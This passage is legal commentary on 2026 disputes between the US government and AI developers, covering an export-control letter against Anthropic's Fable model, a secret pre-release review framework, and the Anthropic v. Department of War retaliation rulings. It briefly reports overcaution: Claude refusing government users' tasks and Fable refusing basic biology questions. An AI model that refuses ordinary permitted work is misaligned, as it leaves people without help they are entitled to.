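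Legion alleged that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and violated the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which the Berman Amendment to IEEPA protects. That argument faced an obvious obstacle, because Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such protection.

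Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. No judge ruled on the issues the case raised. Diana Shutzer, a Spencer Fane lawyer, said the suit was really about whether an agency may shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

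Legion might have been able to continue the lawsuit. A defendant usually cannot end a case just by stopping the disputed conduct, unless it shows that the conduct is not reasonably likely to resume. Lutnick had expressly kept the option of reimposing the licence requirement, which would have helped Legion on that point. But a small company that has its product back has little reason to spend money on a precedent that would mostly benefit others.

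### What a court may review

People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act. It requires agencies to give notice of most new rules and take public comments, and it lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. An agency that drops a settled position, as the bureau seems to have done with its three advisory opinions, normally has to explain why.

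Almost none of this applies to export controls. In the Export Control Reform Act, Congress exempted officials' functions under the statute from both the rulemaking and the judicial review provisions (US Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2018). Civil penalties are an exception, because Commerce must offer a hearing before imposing them. But to get a hearing, Anthropic would have had to disobey the letter and risk prosecution.

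The previous export statute contained a similar exclusion. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, studied that provision and concluded that it was unnecessary and that Congress should repeal it. A National Academy of Sciences study agreed. Congress nevertheless included the current exclusion in the 2018 act.

The bureau does not have to consult much inside the government either. Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that the June letter had gone through no interagency review. The four House members had asked whether the power over emerging technologies separately requires the bureau to consult other agencies and notify the public. Even if it does, a company could not easily get a court to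 enforce that requirement.

A challenger can still argue that an official acted entirely without authority. Courts allow such claims outside the Administrative Procedure Act, but only for an obvious violation of a clear statutory limit. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared them to a Hail Mary pass and said they rarely succeed. Legion's argument that hosted access is not an export was a good reading of the regulations, but it may not meet this test, because the government needs only a defensible reading of its own.

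Constitutional claims are the main exception. The Supreme Court does not read a statute as barring them unless Congress has made that intention very clear, and in this act Congress excluded only the Administrative Procedure Act. Judges usually prefer to rule on the statute, but this exclusion gives challengers a reason to bring constitutional claims instead. A court may give full consideration only to a company's free speech argument, even if that argument is doubtful and its argument about the word "release" is strong.

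### The free-speech claim Anthropic could have brought

Anthropic publicly objected to the evidence and the procedure, but did not mention free speech. If it had sued under the First Amendment, it would first have had to say whose speech the order restricted. A claim that every answer from Fable is Anthropic's own speech would have faced the objections that Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein raise. Anthropic would have had a stronger claim on behalf of users, because they write with the model and read what it produces.

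The government could have answered that American users lost access because of Anthropic's decision. Lutnick restricted only foreigners, and most foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights. *Smith v. California* (1959) is a good precedent against this argument. Los Angeles punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because a cautious bookseller would sell only what he had read, and the public would lose lawful books too. Anthropic likewise faced criminal penalties for serving even one foreigner, and it had no reliable way to check nationality and no time to build one.

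This argument would weaken if Anthropic later found a way to check passports, because Americans could then regain access and the order would restrict only foreigners. Foreign nationals living in the United States have First Amendment rights, so an Indian student at a university in Ohio would still have a claim. But that claim would cover far fewer people than a challenge to a shutdown that affected everyone.

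Anthropic's best argument would have been that the order imposed a licence requirement without standards. The company needed permission before foreigners could use the model, but there were no published criteria for granting it and the order provided none of the safeguards in *Freedman*. Even a judge who doubted that a model is speech might worry that officials could use such a power to punish a company for its views. A judge could also have accepted the argument without deciding how dangerous Fable was. But the government could have responded by writing criteria and reissuing the order.

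A challenge to the restriction itself would have been harder to win. The government would have cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* and asked the court to trust its prediction about foreign intelligence services. A judge might well have restored access for Americans while leaving the ban on foreign users in place. That ruling would have been hard to carry out until Anthropic could separate American users from foreign ones.

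Anthropic could also have made a plausible claim of retaliation in June, though it would have been far from proved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. In a separate case about the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, a federal judge later found "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment" (*Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order*, 2026). But that ruling concerned earlier measures by a different department. To defend the June letter, the government could point to the Amazon report, its quick withdrawal of the controls, and its request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6.

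The judge in the supply-chain case also ruled for Anthropic on the ground that the Pentagon's decision was arbitrary and capricious. Anthropic could not have used that ground against the Commerce letter, because the export statute excludes it.

### Why Anthropic negotiated

Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, whereas Bernstein waited more than four years for an appeals ruling that the court then withdrew. An emergency injunction could have come much faster, but even a few weeks is a long time for a company whose newest product is switched off while competitors sell theirs. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public, and investors would not have liked an open-ended fight over whether it could serve foreign customers.

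A lawsuit could also have made Anthropic's legal position worse. If a court had held that hosted access is an export, the same power would have covered all of Anthropic's later models and its competitors' models. The company also expected to need the government's cooperation on future releases. The software vendors who kept quiet about the encryption rules in the 1990s had been in much the same position.

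The government had reasons to settle too. Its reading of the regulations was untested and might have lost in court. Rozenshtein observed that a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. By withdrawing the letter, Commerce could still threaten such restrictions, which no court had ruled unlawful. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers who skip the voluntary process now know the bureau can restrict their models. Anthropic accepted continuing commitments on later models as part of the settlement, so the bureau's power had some effect even after the order ended.

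### New rules and a pending bill

The entry for weights is gone, and the bureau has not replaced it with a general rule on hosted models. Its 2026 rule on remote access concerns the chips that train and run models. Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

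Mayer Brown suggests the bureau could instead use 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for newly important technologies. The bureau would publish technical thresholds there, so developers would know in advance which models needed a licence. This would answer much of the complaint about standards, but it would not settle whether a foreigner's question to a hosted model is an export, because an item on the control list needs a licence only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers it.

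The Remote Access Security Act, which was still pending at the end of June 2026, would address that gap. If it becomes law, a company in Anthropic's position will lose most of its argument that the bureau has no power over remote use, and will depend even more on the First Amendment. The bureau will still have to show that the model is a controlled item.

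## Government pressure without a formal order

Officials can delay a model's release without an export letter if its developer holds it back at their request. The First Amendment allows them to ask. For example, a general may call an editor and persuade her to drop a story by arguing that it would endanger soldiers. Courts call this persuasion. If he threatens her newspaper with a tax audit instead, the government is suppressing a story it could not lawfully ban, which courts call coercion. Since June 2026, the White House has reviewed leading AI models before release under an arrangement it calls voluntary, but people disagree about whether this is persuasion or coercion.

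### How courts tell persuasion from coercion

In 1956 Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. The commission could not ban a book, so it sent notices to Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesaler that distributed Bantam's paperbacks in most of the state. In the notices, the commission listed titles it considered unfit for readers under 18, thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. The firm stopped selling the listed books and returned its unsold copies.

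In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), Rhode Island argued that its commission's notices were only advice, which the wholesaler, Silverstein, was free to ignore. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. Justice Brennan treated the notices as a prior restraint without safeguards, since the commission gave nobody a hearing and no judge reviewed its lists. The state could have prosecuted anyone who sold an obscene book, but it could not use threats against the wholesaler to avoid a trial. Brennan still allowed officials to advise a bookseller if they genuinely want to help the bookseller stay within the law.

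*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) involved a regulator with much more power. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), she then met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and told them that she would be less interested in their breaches of insurance law if they stopped insuring gun groups. She also urged the banks and insurers she supervised to consider how dealing with the NRA might harm their reputations.

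The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that Vullo could criticise the NRA as harshly as she liked and could enforce insurance law, but could not use that power to punish the group's advocacy. It made no difference that some of the insurance policies really were illegal. A court has to ask whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech. Sotomayor considered four factors that lower courts had used:

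1. the official's wording and tone
2. whether the official has regulatory power over the person who received the message
3. whether that person perceived a threat
4. whether the official referred to adverse consequences

No single factor decides the case, and a threat does not have to be explicit.

Four weeks later, in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court showed how hard it can be to bring such a claim. Two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pressured Facebook, Twitter and other platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, found that no plaintiff had standing, meaning a personal injury that the defendants caused and a court could remedy. The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts, and had begun doing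 so before many of the contacts with officials. Each plaintiff had to connect a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's decision about that plaintiff's posts. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show that the injury was likely to happen again soon, but most of the pressure had already died down.

Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that one plaintiff, a health activist in Louisiana, had proved enough. He warned that officials would learn to coerce more subtly than Vullo had. That is a real risk, because a victim without a clear record of a threat has little evidence of what caused the harm.

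### The June 2 order

The government was testing unreleased AI models well before it issued any order on the subject. Anthropic and OpenAI had submitted theirs voluntarily since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to share early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs these tests.

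President Trump called off a signing ceremony for an AI order that month because he disliked the text. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Newsday. On June 2 he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

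The order also directed agencies to design a "voluntary framework" under which a developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, although the law firm HSF Kramer describes this as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before everyone else.

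Nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers limited protection, because it restricts only what the framework authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore send its export letter to Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. By its own terms, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

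### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic got its models back after making commitments. In his letter of June 26, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article. Fable's new safeguards sent some cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, and some users complained that Fable now refused basic biology questions.

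On the same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested the limited launch after it showed them its plans and what the models could do. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes all these statements. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration.

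### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework was finished but would not describe it. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Adam Conner, head of technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement de facto licensing. He noted in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

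Protect Democracy, a nonprofit watchdog, sued on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act for records showing the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the trusted partners. The administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

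On October 30 the government told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny reports that they include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, and 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners officials had cleared to use a model before its release. The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for national security records. That exemption covers only properly classified information, so relying on it is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. No court had ruled on the government's reasons for withholding the records by early November.

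### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe the accord's commitments as voluntary, and Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* uses the phrase "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as the companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

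The Accord had no deadlines until December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on some with a White House task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

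### The case that this is cooperation

Two leading developers had let the government test their models for about two years before Commerce restricted one of them, so fear of an export letter cannot explain why they began. They also have good reasons to continue. Government testers may know about threats that a company is unaware of, and a developer whose model later causes harm will want to show that officials examined it first. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, before any order. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic's chief executive published an open letter in June calling for more regulation to block unsafe releases.

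The public record of the GPT-5.6 launch contains a request but no threat. The delay was short, and approval reportedly came 12 days after the limited launch. The government also says it chose the trusted partners from customer lists that developers submitted, which suggests that companies had a good deal of influence over who got early access. On this view, the developers resemble the platforms in *Murthy*, which had their own reasons for doing what officials wanted.

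The Accord is even easier to defend as cooperation, because a company that hires its own auditor and reports to its own board has not given officials a veto over anything it publishes. The White House is considering giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But governments often ask an industry to regulate itself before they legislate, and a proposal that needs congressional approval is a much weaker threat than a letter that takes effect the same day.

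### The case that this is licensing backed by threat

Conner argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Officials set a secret standard, decide who may use a model early and tell the company when it may launch. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 launch, Commerce had shown what could happen to a developer that officials thought uncooperative. Conner accepts that the measures against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. He objects to secret, unchecked power, and gives the example of officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee.

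Some officials had wanted a formal system. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. Another Just Security article argues that mandatory preclearance would need a statute, and that courts would quickly block it without one. If so, officials have a strong reason to seek the same result by agreement, since a developer that agrees does not go to court.

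The *Vullo* factors support this view more strongly for the GPT-5.6 request than for the Accord. On wording, the request seems to have been polite, but so were the notices in *Bantam Books*. On regulatory power, Commerce can impose a licence requirement on one company overnight, with little prospect of court review. Its authority over hosted models is doubtful, but Rhode Island's commission had no authority to ban books, and the Court still thought its notices coercive. A developer has to consider how a court might rule and what officials might do before then.

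Some evidence suggests that developers perceived a threat. OpenAI abandoned a planned launch and publicly regretted it. HSF Kramer advises businesses that staying out of the review is risky because export controls could come suddenly, and that cooperation may work better than a lawsuit. Developers had also seen the government take other measures against Anthropic. A federal judge held those measures unlawful in August, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

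The best evidence of adverse consequences comes from Lutnick and Kessler. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, so they are voluntary only in the sense that a settlement is. Kessler's July remark about developers who skip the voluntary process cannot have caused OpenAI to agree to its limited launch, because OpenAI had already done so. But a developer deciding whether to submit its next model could reasonably take the remark as a warning.

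Anthropic had let officials see Fable before its release, which makes it harder to argue that Commerce punished the company for refusing to take part. On Sacks's account of the jailbreak, the order looks more like a penalty for refusing a later request. If Anthropic's account is right, Commerce issued the order even though the company had cooperated, and other developers may conclude that they need to agree to whatever officials ask.

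On this evidence, the GPT-5.6 launch is close to the line between persuasion and coercion, and a court would probably want to see what officials told OpenAI. A written hint about export controls would make coercion fairly easy to prove. Without one, the timing alone might be enough for a lawsuit to proceed, as the NRA's did, but probably not for it to succeed.

### Coercion that does not suppress speech

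A plaintiff who proved coercion would still have to show that officials were suppressing speech. Rhode Island's commission disliked certain books and Vullo disliked the NRA's advocacy, while the June order addresses hacking ability. If the government could lawfully order a 30-day delay because of that ability, a threat that produced the same delay might exceed an agency's powers without violating the First Amendment. The government would also argue that a hosted service is not speech.

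*Bantam Books* partly helps the plaintiff. Brennan condemned the notices even though some of the listed books might have had no constitutional protection, because officials had decided which ones to suppress without a hearing or a judge. Secret criteria for releasing models have the same fault, at least where people use those models to read and write. Nobody has shown that officials asked for changes to a model's political answers, which would make the claim much stronger.

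### Who could sue if the developers consent

A developer that complied under coercion could still sue, because its consent would not make the officials' threat lawful. It would probably prefer not to, because it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model and would struggle to argue in court that the review was coercive after praising it at the White House. A developer that refused the review and then received an export letter would have a stronger case and less to lose.

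In *Bantam Books*, Silverstein never challenged the commission, but the Court let four publishers sue because the notices were meant to keep their books off the shelves. Brennan pointed out that a wholesaler who loses a few titles has little reason to go to court, while the publisher has much more at stake. A model's users can make a similar argument, because a business that depends on a model may suffer more from a delay than the developer does. But the commission was trying to suppress the publishers' books, whereas officials who delay a model are not usually trying to suppress anything its users have written.

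*Murthy* would be an obstacle for users who rely on a right to receive a model's answers. The plaintiffs in that case also claimed a right to read what others had posted, and Barrett called that theory "startlingly broad". She required a concrete, specific connection between the listener and the speaker. A paying customer whose software runs on OpenAI's models has a closer connection than someone who only wanted to try GPT-5.6, but a court would first have to accept that the model's answers come from a speaker.

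Customers would find causation easier to prove than the social media users did, because OpenAI said publicly that it limited the launch at the government's request. They would have more trouble showing that an injunction would help them. GPT-5.6 has been widely available since July, so they would have to prove that officials will probably delay another model they need and that its developer would otherwise release it sooner. They would also be unlikely to win damages. A federal statute let the NRA seek damages from Vullo because she was a state official, but an appeals court later held her immune. No such statute covers federal officials, and in 2022 the Supreme Court refused to create a similar remedy for First Amendment retaliation.

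Researchers left off the list of trusted partners have a different injury, because their rivals can study a model that they cannot. A researcher excluded for criticising the administration could bring a strong claim, but she would need to know that officials had considered her and why they rejected her. The government is withholding the messages that name the partners it approved. Protect Democracy adds that independent and open-source developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the administration also largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework.

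A lawsuit against the June 2 order itself would probably fail. In August 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed several states' challenge to directives on postal ballots. It held that the states had no standing because the disputed text "neither requires nor forbids anything of anyone outside the executive branch", according to CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026). The June order's testing provisions likewise give instructions only to federal agencies, so a challenger would have to contest what officials did to a particular model.

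Protect Democracy avoided most of these difficulties by suing for records, which anyone can do after an agency refuses their request. Its lawsuit cannot establish that the review is unconstitutional. But users and researchers may learn whether officials made threats and whom they excluded if a judge orders the government to release the framework or its messages to developers. Until then, quite possibly nobody will be able to bring a First Amendment case if the developers stay silent.

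## Punishing a developer for what it says: Anthropic v. Department of War

In an earlier dispute, Anthropic argued publicly in early 2026 with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over how the military could use its Claude models. The administration then cut the company off from federal work. Anthropic sued in two courts, claiming that officials had retaliated against it for protected speech. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August, but a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it in September.

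A retaliation claim avoids the question of whether a model is speech. The First Amendment plainly protects a chief executive's essays and interviews, so the argument is mostly about why officials acted.

### What a retaliation claim requires

A plaintiff has to prove three things, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026):

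1. The plaintiff did something that the First Amendment protects.
2. The government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motive for that response.

The burden then shifts to the government, which must show that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it lawfully could have.

This approach to mixed motives comes from a 1977 Supreme Court case about Fred Doyle, a teacher in Ohio. His school board said it refused to renew his contract because he had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' clothes and had made obscene gestures at students. The First Amendment protected the call to the station but not the gestures. The Court sent the case back so that the board could try to prove that it would have let Doyle go for the gestures alone. Anthropic had similarly both refused a contract term and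 criticised the Pentagon in public.

Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. An Illinois school board fired Marvin Pickering, a teacher, after he wrote to a newspaper about its spending. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1968, but it told judges to weigh an employee's interest in discussing public affairs against the government's interest in running its services well. In 1996 the Court extended this balancing test, now called the *Pickering* framework, to government contractors in a case about a Kansas rubbish hauler who had criticised county officials.

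Under *Pickering*, the government can win even if it acted because of the speech. For example, a city can probably drop an advertising firm that ridicules the campaign the city hired it to run. But the city could not fine the firm for that ridicule, because a government imposes fines as a sovereign, not as a customer.

### Two limits that Anthropic would not drop

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose and attack a target without a person deciding.

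In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". According to the California court's order, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

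Both sides argued their positions publicly. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo promising "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or compel it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

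At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He ordered the supply-chain label and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On March 3 he signed formal determinations under two procurement statutes.

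In California, Anthropic challenged one determination and the February 27 orders. It had to challenge the other determination in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress allows such cases only there. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other determination, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during a war.

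### Judge Lin: punishment for criticism

In the California case, the government argued that speech connected to contract negotiations could not be protected. Lin rejected this, citing a Supreme Court decision that treated a union's bargaining with a state as a matter of great public concern. Anthropic was discussing how far a government should use AI on a battlefield or on its own citizens, which is hard to describe as a private commercial matter.

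The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage others from speaking. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company because they were worried about the consequences of working with it.

The two posts were important evidence of motive, because officials rarely put their anger at a critic in writing when they announce a penalty. Lin also relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company had begun acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press" and that this had raised the risk. His other reasons included the contract terms and an Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation. But nobody in the government had recorded any concern that Anthropic was a supply-chain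 risk until the dispute became public.

The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin found that it had not shown this. Anthropic had imposed the same two limits for two years while officials praised its work and gave it security clearances. Government lawyers also said in a filing that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin inferred that accepting the term on February 27 would not have spared Anthropic those measures.

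The first point is weaker than it looks, because the Pentagon had only recently asked Anthropic to drop the limits. A customer may accept a restriction for two years and still lose trust in a supplier that refuses to remove it. The second point is also questionable, because a refusal on February 27 could itself have caused the fear of secret changes. Lin's strongest evidence is that officials negotiated for months without mentioning a security threat and then announced one the day after Amodei's statement.

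#### Security reasons that did not fit

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before installing it. The government offered nothing to contradict this. In a court declaration on March 17, Michael still said that such interference was reasonably likely. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates.

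Lin found that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos. Lin also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act was inconsistent with the designation, because using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

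The military could both badly need a product and fear its supplier because it has no good substitute, so that last inconsistency is not decisive. The email is much harder to explain, since a customer that really expected a supplier to sabotage the software would hardly be close to signing a new contract with that supplier.

#### Customer or sovereign

Government lawyers wanted Lin to apply the *Pickering* framework because the case concerned contracts. At a hearing in July she asked about a contractor that lost its work because of unrelated business with Anthropic. The Justice Department's lawyer replied that courts did not appear to have extended *Pickering* that far, according to Lawfare.

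Lin held that the government had acted as a sovereign. A customer that only wanted different software would have cancelled its contract and bought another product. The government instead permanently barred Anthropic from all federal work, including at agencies with no role in national security, and told private companies to stop dealing with it. By publicly calling Anthropic a threat, officials were also warning other AI companies.

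She added that Anthropic would win even under *Pickering*, because the measures went far beyond what was reasonable to protect against the supposed risk. She quoted *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* for the rule that deferring to the government on national security does not mean giving up judicial review. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and it left officials free to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

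### The D.C. Circuit: a refused contract term

On September 25, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld Hegseth's other determination. That determination excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 act on federal technology purchases. The act lets an agency head bar contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work, if this is necessary to reduce a supply-chain risk and no milder measure is reasonably available.

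The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and such restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

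Lin had considered what seem to be some of the same incidents and gave them much less weight. In one, Claude refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the February measures that the company had no objection.

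The majority's concern about unexpected refusals is still reasonable. A commander needs to know whether software will work, even if its maker is honest. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues for the government that a supplier's power to withhold or alter technology creates a risk even without any intent to sabotage. However, the 2018 act refers to the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, "or otherwise manipulate" it. Calling a restriction manipulation is a stretch when Anthropic described it openly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described different threats.

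On the First Amendment, Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". This is like finding that the school board in Doyle's case acted because of his gestures. Hegseth's ultimatum gives the finding some support, because he demanded that Anthropic accept the term, not that Amodei stop giving interviews.

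But Lin had identified a different motive, anger at Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon. Officials could resent that criticism even if they did not care what the company thought about AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the argument in May, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes her dissent as concerning whether Anthropic fell within the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. It says she argued that Anthropic did, but this must be an error, because that was the majority's position. If Anthropic fell outside the definition, the exclusion was unlawful whatever Hegseth's motive, and the court did not need to decide the First Amendment claim.

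### How far the two rulings conflict

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on the Pentagon's national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on technology that federal agencies buy |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Measures under review | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, and the § 3252 designation | The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from contracts and subcontracts |
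| Security evidence the court stressed | Anthropic cannot change an installed model, and the Pentagon tests new ones | Claude had refused government tasks, and a dispute arose over a military operation |
| Main motive | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Due before the measures, and officials gave none | Prompt notice and a later chance to reply were enough |

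The Pentagon can obey both rulings. It may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it for civilian customers.

The rulings on the statutes are also compatible, at least in principle. The newer statute covers risks from "any person", while the older one, § 3252, requires an adversary of the United States, so a company could fall under the first without falling under the second. Section 3252 also requires that the adversary might "subvert" a system, which sounds more hostile than the newer statute's "manipulate". Lin concluded that Congress was thinking of covert attacks when it wrote § 3252 and that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on its terms.

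The findings about motive are much harder to reconcile, because Hegseth made both determinations on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court took the Pentagon's reasons largely from an under secretary's memo, apparently the one in which Lin found evidence of retaliation. A judge might say that Hegseth signed the § 3252 designation only out of anger but would have signed the § 4713 exclusion anyway, but it is hard to see what evidence would support that distinction.

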